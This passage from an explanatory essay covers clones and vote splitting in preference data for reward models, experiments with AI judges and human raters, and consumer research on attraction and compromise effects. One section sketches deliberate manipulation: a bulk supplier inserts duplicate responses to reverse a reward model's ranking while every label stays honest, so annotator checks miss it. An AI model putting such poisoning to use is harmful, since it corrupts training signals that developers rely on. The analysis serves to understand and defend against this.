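Procaccia and colleagues turn the informal requirement into a definition. A training algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool $M$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding a response $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$ always gives

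$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } y \in M,$$

where $r$ is the reward before the addition and $r'$ the reward after it. In other words, a close enough copy must get nearly the same score as the original and must leave every other score nearly unchanged. The comparisons before and after must also be representative, meaning that the observed win shares equal those of the whole population. This keeps ordinary sampling noise from counting as a failure.

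The definition is stricter than Tideman's, which requires only that clones not change the outcome of an election. This is reasonable for a reward model because training uses the scores of all the responses, not just the best one. The definition is weaker in another way, since it covers only copies that are close in content. Two responses that annotators happen to rank next to each other needn't count as copies.

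The regularized Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues needs only one population, with three groups of annotators:

- 40% prefer a to b to c
- 30% prefer c to a to b
- 30% prefer b to c to a

Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, in which a response is favoured 10 to 1 over the one ranked just below it and 100 to 1 over the one two places below. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The win shares, including half a point for each response against itself, sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact clone of c raises a to 2.04 and b to 2.14, which puts b in the lead.

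The clone is at distance zero from c, so no choice of $\epsilon$ can exclude it. Since the order of a and b has reversed, at least one of their scores must have changed by some fixed amount, and the definition fails for any $\delta$ smaller than that amount.

The penalty makes the scores sum to zero, so adding a clone of a low-scoring response slightly raises all the other scores, even when one Bradley–Terry model generates every label. This shift violates the definition but is harmless, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. The failure in the example with a, b and c is more serious because the gap changes sign, which reverses the order.

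### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect with generated text. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, then choose between two descriptions while playing a visitor with particular tastes. Forty percent of the simulated visitors really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food. Another 30% put food first, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% put art first, then food, then romance. These are the three groups from the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

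Each of the two datasets contained 1,000 comparisons. For the first, the researchers drew the topic of each description at random from the three topics. For the second, they added "restaurants", a near-clone of food, as a fourth topic and did not change the visitors' tastes. They converted the descriptions to embeddings, trained a small neural network on them as the reward model, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

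Descriptions focused on romance received the highest average reward with the first dataset, while those focused on art did with the second. The theory predicts a shift in this direction. If the visitors always follow their stated tastes, art beats food 70% of the time and romance beats it only 40% of the time, so doubling the amount of food-related text favours art over romance. The experiment also goes beyond the theorem, because nearly every description was new and appeared in a single comparison, so the network had to learn from similarities between texts, as real reward models do.

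The effect is probably real, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are too large for the change to be due to chance. But under the tastes they specified, romance should lead art by only 3.3 percentage points in the first dataset (counting each topic's comparisons with itself), and the standard error of that lead with 1,000 labels is about 2.5 points. About one in ten new datasets would therefore put art first even without a clone. Repeating the training runs averages out the randomness in training, but not the sampling error in a fixed set of labels.

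The study is also limited to one prompt and to AI annotators whose tastes form a cycle, the pattern that makes the fit fail in the proof. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "describe Paris" might mix the topics instead of falling into such distinct categories. They leave open how common clones are in practice and which populations of annotators make them a problem.

### Adding duplicates on purpose

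Someone who can add responses to the pool could use the same effect deliberately. In their published abstract, Procaccia and colleagues cite "adversarial manipulation" alongside accidental repetition as a reason datasets become unbalanced, but they describe no actual case.

To raise B above A, the manipulator would add copies of a response that B does much better against than A does. In the electorate, C is such a response. Each copy of C adds 0.15 more to B's total of win shares than to A's, which exceeds A's original lead of 0.05. As in the Borda election, an inferior copy of B would be more efficient, adding about 0.40 more to B's total than to A's if annotators reliably noticed the flaw.

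Every label in this scheme is honest, so checks on annotators, such as comparing their answers with those of trusted annotators, would not detect it. Those checks might catch a different kind of manipulation that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of, in which annotators misreport their preferences to influence the reward, as voters can under the Borda count.

Manipulating the reward with duplicates would be harder in a large training set than in a three-response pool. The manipulator needs to know roughly how the responses fare against one another, and A's lead over B may be much larger relative to the shift one copy can cause. Changing a model's general behaviour would presumably also take duplicates across many prompts. The most plausible manipulator is someone who supplies responses in bulk, such as the developer of a model that contributes to a shared pool.

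### How common duplicates are

Measurements of near-duplication in real preference datasets are hard to find, so the practical size of the problem is uncertain. Developers do look for exact repeats. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of publicly available preference pairs from which its developers removed any record whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched another record's.

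A filter that removes repeated records doesn't rebalance the pool. If C′ differs from C by one word, "B over C" and "B over C′" are different records, so both stay. The filter could also distort win rates where many annotators labelled the same pair. For example, 60 identical records for A over B and 40 for B over A would shrink to one of each, turning A's 60% win rate into a tie.

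## Vote splitting when annotators choose among three or more responses

When annotators pick a favourite from three or more responses, those who like a near-duplicated response split their votes between the copies, as voters do between similar candidates in a plurality election. A reward model fitted to those picks can then give its highest score to a response that most annotators like less than the duplicated one. Vote splitting changes which response annotators pick, which is separate from the distortion that duplicates in the pool cause by changing how often each pair is used in the fit.

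### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce set out his choice rule. As Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model*, Debreu's example was a choice among a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Later writers turned it into a choice of transport. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The car should keep its 50%, and each bus should get 25%. Luce's rule cannot produce these shares. If every pair splits evenly, all three options must have the same weight, so the rule gives each of them a third, and the car's share falls from 50% to about 33%.

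Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give an example in which adding similar options reverses the ranking. A traveller can take a train or a bus, and the buses come in three colours. The traveller takes the bus 60% of the time when only one bus is available, whatever its colour. When all three are available, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20% of the time.

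Economists call this the duplicates problem. Gul and colleagues solve it with a rule in which people first choose an attribute, with probability proportional to its weight, and then choose among the options that have it. If "bus" has weight 3 and "train" has weight 2, the rule gives exactly the shares above. It is hard to know which attributes matter, because that depends on the person choosing. Two buses of different colours are not duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour. Similarly, two responses with the same content, only one of which uses bullet points, may be duplicates for one annotator but not for another who dislikes bullet points.

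Options can split votes without being exact duplicates. In 1972, Amos Tversky described the similarity effect, in which an added option takes choices mostly from the option it resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, report general agreement that new products behave this way. They also report that managers believe a new product takes the fewest sales from a firm's existing products when it is as different from them as possible. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, list the similarity effect among the three central context effects in preference research and report substantial evidence that all three occur in high-level decisions.

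### A reward that favours the minority's answer

Xu and colleagues apply Debreu's objection to reward models by imagining a population with two types of people. In the egg example, suppose that 60 of 100 annotators want a short answer and are indifferent between A and its near-duplicate A′, while 40 want the fuller answer, B. If annotators see only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. If they see all three, the 60 split evenly between A and A′, and B wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others.

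The standard loss for a choice from a larger set $\mathcal{Y}$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} e^{r_y}} ,$$

which reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss for two responses. Its average is lowest when the predicted shares match the observed ones, so the three-way choices give

$$r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{40}{30} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29 .$$

In the two-way choices, A leads instead, by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. When annotators see $n$ copies of the short answer, B leads each copy by $\ln(2n/3)$, so the error grows with every added copy.

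Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 18. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data, the trained model produces only the minority's kind of answer. This is partly because their penalty for departing from the reference model stays fixed while the reward term grows with the size of the dataset. In ordinary DPO the two grow together, so the shift is large but finite.

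In the egg example, every choice set contains two short answers and one long one. Xu and colleagues also consider choice sets that a developer fills by sampling from a language model. Let $p$ be the majority's share of the annotators, $\zeta$ the probability that a sampled response is of the kind the majority likes, and $K$ the number of responses in each set. The fitted reward favours the minority's kind if

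$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K} .$$

$F$ is the average proportion of majority-type responses in choice sets that contain both kinds. (If a set contains only one kind, the choice doesn't show which kind is better.) $F$ sets the threshold because a reward model that scored both kinds equally would predict that every response in a set is equally likely to win, and therefore that majority-type responses win a fraction $F$ of the mixed sets. The fraction they actually win is $p$. If $p < F$, lowering their score improves the fit.

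When 80% of sampled responses are of the kind the majority prefers, the majority must exceed 50% of annotators for choice sets of two, 60% for three and about 66% for four. The threshold is about 77% for nine responses and approaches 80% as the sets grow. A 60% majority is exactly at the threshold with three responses and below it with four. Any majority exceeds the threshold for pairs in this model, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind, which makes $F$ one half whatever mix of responses is sampled.

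The threshold rises with $\zeta$, so the risk is greatest when the model already gives most people what they want. This could undo progress over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 70% of annotators like one kind of answer and each annotator picks from four. Early rounds would correctly make that kind more common, but once it made up about 88% of samples, new choices would start to lower its score.

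### An experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Both answered no, but GPT-3.5 tended to be brief and GPT-4 tended to add background. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and for one that would help it learn more in the other 70%.

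The researchers built two training sets of 800 choices each. Each choice in the first set was between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and each choice in the second was between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. Under Luce's rule, the two extra GPT-4 answers should have cut the GPT-3.5 answer's share from 30% to 12.5%, but they mostly took votes from the other GPT-4 answer.

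The reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs when trained on the two-way choices. When trained on the four-way choices, it was right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is as expected, since each GPT-4 answer won about 23% of the four-way choices and the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%.

The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make this error on real text, but not how often it happens. The published results cover one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for others. They fixed the mix at three to one and gave the annotators two sharply different roles. Their loss used each four-way choice directly, whereas most developers first convert judgements into pairs.

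### Which pairs a developer keeps

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices could give more robust results. Whether it does depends on which pairs the developer keeps. The table shows four ways of converting the choices of the 100 annotators who see A, A′ and B. Those who like short answers rank A and A′, in random order, above B, and the others rank B first.

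| Pairs kept from each judgement | A over B | B over A | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite over each other response | 30 | 40 | −0.29 |
| Favourite over one other response, drawn at random | 15 | 20 | −0.29 |
| Every pair in a full ranking | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Top of the ranking over the bottom | 30 | 20 | 0.41 |

The first conversion doesn't help, because when everyone chooses from the same set, the counts for any two responses are in the same ratio as their shares of the vote, and the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the same wrong gap. The 30 annotators who picked A′ also prefer A to B, but their choices are recorded only as A′ beating A and A′ beating B, so half of the people who prefer A to B leave no record of that preference. Drawing one rejected response at random discards half of the pairs without changing their proportions.

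A full ranking can be converted into pairwise comparisons, which recovers the preferences that are missing when annotators pick only one response. InstructGPT's developers used this conversion, so their data should be largely free of vote splitting despite the large choice sets. Duplicates can still change average win rates in such data, as they did in the 100-voter electorate. HelpSteer3's annotators saw only two responses at a time, so vote splitting could not occur.

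UltraFeedback stores GPT-4's scores for four responses per prompt, so whoever trains on the data decides how to convert the scores into preference pairs. Comparing every pair of scores corresponds to the third row of the table. Pairing the top-scoring response with a random other one corresponds to the second row and reintroduces vote splitting, even though the scores contain enough information to avoid it.

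The LLM-jp-4 developers keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This works in the table because B is always ranked first or last. If a fourth response, W, is added and everyone ranks it last, the records become 30 for A over W, 30 for A′ over W and 40 for B over W, and none of them compares A with B. The labels for each pair all agree, so only the penalty on large scores keeps the fitted scores finite. The penalty limits A's score more than B's because A has fewer labels pushing its score up, so B again scores highest.

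Datasets like these usually have one judgement per prompt, not 100, but the same proportions can arise across prompts. Suppose the short kind of answer is better for 60% of prompts, and each prompt comes with two short answers and one long one. If the favourite is paired with each of the other responses, every 100 prompts yield 60 pairs in which a short answer beats a long one and 80 in which a long answer beats a short one. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt will learn to score long answers higher. The effect should be weaker where the prompt makes clear what the user needs, because the model can then learn which kind of answer suits which prompt.

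Data are most vulnerable to vote splitting when a product records only the response a person picks. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer service worker. The worker sends one of them or writes another, and the developer uses that choice to improve later suggestions. Nobody ranks the unsent replies, so the developer can't later recover the preferences between every pair.

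Three-way choices can be more useful than pairs because they can reveal which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-way comparisons cannot reveal this under a standard model of choice. The problem in the egg example comes from fitting three-way choices with a model that doesn't use this information.

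### Two training methods that fail even with pairs

Some methods go wrong because of duplicates that no annotator sees. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model's answers reflect the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, the model should express the first idea 60% of the time. The method fits the pairwise preferences using the log-probability of a text as its reward, so a 60–40 vote makes each text expressing the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each text expressing the second.

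The trouble is that this fixes the probability of individual texts and not of ideas. Xu and colleagues suppose that there are 10 equivalent ways to write the first idea and $n$ ways to write the second. Leaving aside the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the model expresses the first idea with probability

$$\frac{1.5 \times 10}{1.5 \times 10 + n} = \frac{15}{15+n} .$$

This is 60% if $n$ is 10, as intended, but only 13% if $n$ is 100 and 1.5% if $n$ is 1,000. The votes are the same in every case because the number of other ways to phrase an answer doesn't affect how people choose between the two in front of them.

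Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same weakness. For each pair, its loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \delta - \ln\frac{P(\text{chosen})}{P(\text{rejected})}\right),$$

so it pushes the chosen text's log-probability above the rejected one's until the lead reaches a margin $\delta$. When 60% of the labels favour the first idea, the average loss is lowest if each text expressing it is $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as each text expressing the second. That factor is also fixed, so enough ways of writing the second idea will outweigh it. With a margin of 1 and the same 10 and 100 wordings, the model would express the majority's idea only 21% of the time.

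DPO avoids this problem because it compares each text's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. If an idea has many wordings, the reference model already divides the idea's probability among them, so the number of wordings cancels out.

Xu and colleagues predict that inclusive learning and SLiC will make real models wordier. An idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent phrasings than one that takes ten, so the longer idea would tend to win even if fewer people prefer it. This reasoning is sound for their simplified model, which has one adjustable number for each kind of text. They did not train a real language model to test the prediction, and length could affect such a model in other ways.

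### Four AI judges and a third answer

The two-type model assumes that annotators treat near-duplicates as interchangeable. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI judges do so. Most of the paper concerns votes between related models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. Those votes can't reveal vote splitting because the site shows only two answers at a time, so the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they controlled the choice set.

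Eight inexpensive models each answered 200 prompts from the site. The models included four sibling pairs. Two pairs were successive versions, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two differed in size, such as Qwen3 14B and 32B. The four judges came from different labs: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 nano. They saw two or three answers to a prompt and replied with the letter of the best one, making 138,400 judgements.

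The test compares two choice sets. One contains an answer from model S, one from its sibling S′ and one from an unrelated outsider, T. The other replaces S′ with a placebo, U, from a different lab. The measure is the difference in log-odds

$$\delta = \ln\frac{P(T)}{P(S)}\bigg|_{\{S,\,S',\,T\}} - \;\ln\frac{P(T)}{P(S)}\bigg|_{\{S,\,U,\,T\}} .$$

Under Luce's rule, $\delta$ is zero because adding S′ doesn't change the odds between T and S. If S′ takes votes mainly from S, $\delta$ is positive. An attraction effect in favour of S would make $\delta$ negative.

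The placebo has to be about as strong as the sibling it replaces. A judge that sometimes picks by position, regardless of content, pulls all the shares towards one third, and the resulting change in the odds depends on how strong the third answer is. Rotating the order of the answers doesn't remove this distortion. Bakshi and colleagues therefore chose as U the model whose score in two-way comparisons was closest to that of S′.

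Averaged over the four judges, $\delta$ was +0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. It was positive for every judge and in 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and choice set. The average was the same with randomly chosen placebos, and also for the two judges whose results were not used to choose the matched placebos.

The effect is real but small. A shift of 0.10 would turn an even split between T and S into 52.5% for T. If three answers were equally good and two of them were perfect duplicates, the shift would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In the nested logit, a standard model of choice among similar options, two equally good answers in the same group count together as $2^{\lambda}$ answers. They count as two under Luce's rule ($\lambda = 1$) and as one if they are perfect duplicates ($\lambda = 0$). Most of the fitted values were between 0.8 and 0.95, so two sibling answers counted as roughly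 1.75 to 1.9. The clear exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 on pairs of different sizes, where $\lambda$ was 1.21 and the larger sibling took votes from the outsider instead.

Sibling models are not exact duplicates, and their answers to a prompt can differ in quality and content. Two samples from the same model are probably more similar, so they might split votes more, but the experiment did not include such pairs.

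### Pooling across prompts

Part of the +0.10 may come from adding up choices over different prompts. Suppose a judge follows Luce's rule exactly on every prompt. On half of the prompts it prefers either sibling to the outsider by 3 to 1, and on the other half it prefers the outsider to either sibling by 3 to 1. The placebo is always as good as the outsider. The shares of the vote are then:

| Choice set | First half: S, T | Second half: S, T | Overall: S, T |
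|---|---|---|---|
| S, S′, T | 43%, 14% | 20%, 60% | 31%, 37% |
| S, U, T | 60%, 20% | 14%, 43% | 37%, 31% |

Overall, T trails S when the third answer is the placebo and leads S when it is the sibling, even though the odds between S and T on each prompt stay the same. The lead changes because the siblings do well and badly on the same prompts. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the correlation between two models' win shares across prompts was 0.35 for successive versions, 0.27 for different sizes, and 0.09 for unrelated models.

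Comparing odds within prompts reduced the average shift to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift also varied by judge. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each showed a clear shift of +0.12, while the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were −0.04 and −0.10, with intervals that included zero.

The within-prompt result matters more for reward models, because a reward model scores a response to a particular prompt and can in principle learn that an answer is good for one prompt and bad for another. The pooled result is still relevant where the reward model misses such differences. But the experiment gives only weak evidence that an AI judge choosing repeatedly among the same three answers will split its votes between similar ones. A single judge with stable preferences plausibly would not. In the model of Xu and colleagues, votes split because people have different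 preferences, and four judges with the same instructions may not differ much in that way.

### Ratings from people

Human evidence comes from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 late-2023 models. Participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues analysed the 7,990 opening turns with at least two answers and counted the top-rated answer as the participant's choice.

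People who rated one model's answer unusually high tended to do the same for answers from related models. After adjusting for each model's usual ratings, the correlation between the ratings of two answers on the same screen was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of a model, 0.33 for other models from the same lab and 0.14 for unrelated models. Vote splitting depends on this kind of correlation, because people who like both answers can put only one of them first.

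The choices themselves show much less. A second version shifted the log-odds towards an outsider by 0.17, but the interval (−0.06 to 0.39) included zero, and the estimates for different sizes and for the same lab were close to zero. The only pair with a clear result was Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When they appeared together, the log-odds of choosing an outsider over one of them rose by 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69), which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

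The weak results don't show that people ignore similarity. PRISM contains only two pairs of versions, and if the ratings follow a normal distribution, their correlations imply small shifts of about 0.20 for versions and 0.04 for sizes. A shift of 0.04 would be hard to detect in a dataset of this size. Claude 2.0 and 2.1 were also unusually close to true duplicates, since they gave word-for-word identical answers on 25 of the screens.

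## Attraction and compromise effects in human choice

Consumer researchers have also found the opposite of vote splitting. Adding an inferior near-copy of an option can raise that option's share (the attraction effect), and adding an extreme option can raise the share of the option that becomes the middle choice (the compromise effect). Most of the evidence comes from products described by two numbers each, and since 2014 researchers have disputed how far the attraction effect extends beyond such products.

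### A six-pack that nobody wants

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* reports experiments in which 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets, and film. Each option had two attributes, which for beer were the price of a six-pack and its average quality rating out of 100 in a blind tasting. If the target costs $1.80 and scores 50, and the competitor costs $2.60 and scores 70, neither is better on both attributes. The choice then depends on whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents.

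Picture a chart on which beers get cheaper towards the right and better towards the top. The target is at the lower right and the competitor at the upper left. A decoy must be no better than the target on either attribute and worse on at least one, but it must still beat the competitor on something. Here that means a price of at least $1.80 but below $2.60, and a quality of 50 or less. The researchers tried four positions in this region:

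| Decoy | Price | Quality | Average gain for the target, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Frequency | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Range-frequency | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

A decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across the six products, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. The effect was weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

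The result violates regularity as well as Luce's version of IIA. For example, 44% of students chose one of the cars when there was no decoy, and 66% chose it when a range decoy was present. Regularity rules out any such rise. Only five years earlier, Luce had remarked that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted.

### The middle television

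An added option can make people choose an existing option more often by turning it into the middle one, even if the added option is not inferior to it. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 marketing students to choose among products that included a $350 television with a picture rating of 85 and a $299 television rated 80. Some students also saw a $503 set rated 100, which put the $350 set in the middle. Others saw a $146 set rated 65, which put the $299 set in the middle. The $350 set won 51% of choices as the middle option and 43% as the most expensive. The $299 set won 48% as the middle option and 23% as the cheapest.

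Across five kinds of product, options' shares averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when they were in the middle, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant. The compromise effect works against vote splitting, so Simonson chose extreme televisions that differed greatly from the other two and would not take many of their buyers.

The television figures don't by themselves violate regularity, because some students chose the extreme sets and would have chosen others if those sets had been removed. A test with calculator batteries avoids this problem by keeping the available options the same. Students chose between a battery with a 12-hour life and a 2% chance of corrosion and one with a 14-hour life and a 4% chance, after reading about a third battery that was unavailable. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When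 it lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corrosion, only 40% did.

### Explanations and the decoy positions they predict

The simplest explanation is that people compare options in pairs and favour the one with the most clear wins. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) writes a version of this idea as

$$V_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if option $i$ beats option $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $n_{ij}$ is the weight or attention that the comparison receives. Add the $1.80 beer with a quality of 40. The target clearly beats it, since it costs the same and tastes better. The competitor is better but dearer than both of the others, so suppose neither of its comparisons has a clear winner. With equal weights, the target has one win and the competitor none. Now move the decoy to $2.80. Both the target and the competitor clearly beat it, each has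 one win, and the target loses its advantage.

On this account, a decoy works best when it is obviously worse than the target but not obviously worse than the competitor. That may explain why the range-frequency decoy did worse than the range decoys, since a student had to check both attributes to see that it was inferior. It doesn't explain why the frequency decoy was weak, because a beer of the same quality for 40 cents more is just as easy to reject as one of lower quality at the same price.

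Another explanation is that the decoy changes how large the differences between the other options seem. Without a decoy, the beers' quality ratings run from 50 to 70, so the competitor's 20-point lead covers the whole range. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, which could make that lead look smaller. A decoy priced at $2.20 instead adds a step between the two prices, which could make the target's 80-cent advantage look larger or draw more attention to price. If widening the range were the only cause, the extreme range decoy should have worked better than the ordinary one, but the two had the same effect. The frequency decoy's four-point gain was not statistically significant.

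A related idea, trade-off contrast, concerns the rate at which one attribute buys another. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, illustrate it with three cars:

- A: 25 miles per gallon, $25,000
- B: 35 miles per gallon, $35,000
- C: 36 miles per gallon, $42,000

Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from A to B and $7,000 when moving from B to C, so C makes B look like good value. On this account, decoys work better when they offer a poor rate of exchange compared with the target. The account also requires both attributes to be numbers, or quantities that people can compare like numbers.

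Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best defend. They can defend the target by saying it beats the decoy on every attribute, which is a good reason whatever the listener's tastes. This reason is strongest when the decoy is close to the target and plainly worse. As the added option moves further from the target and becomes less clearly inferior, calling the target a sensible compromise becomes the better argument, so the proposal covers both the attraction and compromise effects.

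To test it, he promised half of the students confidentiality and told the others that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. He measured the attraction effect as a product's share when it dominated a decoy minus its share when its rival dominated one. This effect was on average 17 points larger in the second group. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which was not statistically significant. In a separate study, students expected less criticism for choosing a middle option but did not think it easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy".

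In sequential sampling models, a person's attention moves among the options and attributes, and each comparison adds to or subtracts from the options' running totals. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. Multialternative Decision Field Theory compares each option with the average of the others. Options also inhibit each other, and similar options do so more strongly. When a decoy's total falls below zero, its inhibition changes sign and raises the totals of similar options, so a decoy that is similar to the target but worse favours the target. Other sequential sampling models compare options in pairs.

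Such models can also predict the opposite effect. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood simulated reversals by adding noise to how people perceive the options or by changing how strongly they respond to advantages and disadvantages. Another model produces a reversal if people focus mostly on dissimilar options. This flexibility helps the models fit conflicting results, but it means a decoy's position alone doesn't determine their predictions.

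### Thirty-eight studies and a dispute

Frederick and colleagues argued that the attraction effect largely depends on presenting options as small tables of numbers. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507. It doubled the riskier gamble's share, from 14% to 28%, when the researchers gave the probabilities as numbers, but hardly changed it (24% to 26%) when they drew the probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel. In a second experiment with different gambles, the corresponding shares went from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

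People could evidently read the wheels, since almost nobody chose the decoy and a later group estimated the probabilities accurately. But when the decoy was present, almost the same share of people chose the riskier gamble in both formats. The formats differed mainly when there was no decoy, because the wheels made the riskier gamble more popular. The wheels may have removed the decoy's influence, or they may have already pushed people toward the riskier gamble, as the decoy would have.

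In a cleaner comparison using television sets, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was shown as numerical ratings. When sample images replaced the ratings, the share fell from 53% to 35% with the decoy. The fall was probably due to chance or specific to that setting, because a repeat with 4,033 web users again found an attraction effect with numerical ratings but no effect in either direction with images.

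The 38 studies break down as follows, leaving out one that used only verbal descriptions:

| Presentation | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or otherwise conveyed without numbers | 27 | 0 |

The verbal study is the most relevant to written answers. The researchers reproduced an earlier result with materials that described quality in both words and numbers. When they removed the numbers and kept the words, the effect disappeared. They also repeated five earlier studies, including one by Trueblood and colleagues, that had reported the effect with more realistic options, but could not reproduce any of the results.

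In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 product classes. They got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. With meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

Some of the failures involved a repulsion effect, in which a decoy lowers the target's share. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape reduced the share of people choosing regular grape from 53% to 39%. One proposed explanation is tainting, in which the decoy's flaw makes the target less appealing. For example, a mouldy orange may remind people that oranges go mouldy, which makes them more likely to choose an apple over a fresh orange.

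Repulsion was not the usual result, however. In the 19 comparisons that Frederick and colleagues ran with realistic products, the target lost an average of 5.9 percentage points and the decoy took 6.2, so the competitor's share barely changed. This looks like ordinary vote splitting, with a few people choosing the inferior copy instead of the original. Only one of the 19 results was statistically significant. In that comparison, the researchers added a spring water called "Duck Fart", and the target brand's share fell from 70% to 52%.

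Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the attraction effect depends on certain conditions. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, they said it can fail if people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, have trouble seeing that the decoy is inferior, differ greatly in how they weight the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) saw the condition about strong prior preferences as a limitation of the whole literature, which had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the target and the competitor.

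In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson argued that the failures to replicate were unsurprising because other influences on choice usually matter more. He said that properly designed studies often do find the effect, especially when price is one of the attributes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), he also stressed that the effect occurs only if people see one option as clearly better than the other.

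These replies explain some of the failures better than others. A strong aversion could account for the spring water result, and many people have firm views on cherry and grape. The replies are less convincing for the gambles, where the amounts and probabilities were the same in both formats and people rarely chose the decoy. They are least convincing for a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues, which used real films, met all four conditions and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

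Describing options numerically doesn't guarantee the effect either. Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose among counting jobs described by the number of objects in each task and the number of tasks. In some rounds, the workers then had to do the job they chose. Context effects persisted after this experience, but the attraction and compromise effects were both reversed. A further experiment, using consumer goods and gambles with the same numerical values, suggested that the reversal was robust.

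### Bottles of olive oil

Researchers have reported the attraction effect in honeybees, hummingbirds and slime moulds, which suggests that it doesn't require numerals. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that it depends on quantities, which people can perceive without numbers. People can see that one bottle is twice as large as another, but they can't compare the colours of a red bottle and a green one in this way.

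They showed about 1,500 people a photograph of olive oil bottles and asked which they would buy. A big bottle cost more than a small one, and each decoy was a bottle of the same size and price as its target but with less oil in it. These were the shares:

| Decoy | Chose the small full bottle | Chose the big full bottle |
|---|---|---|
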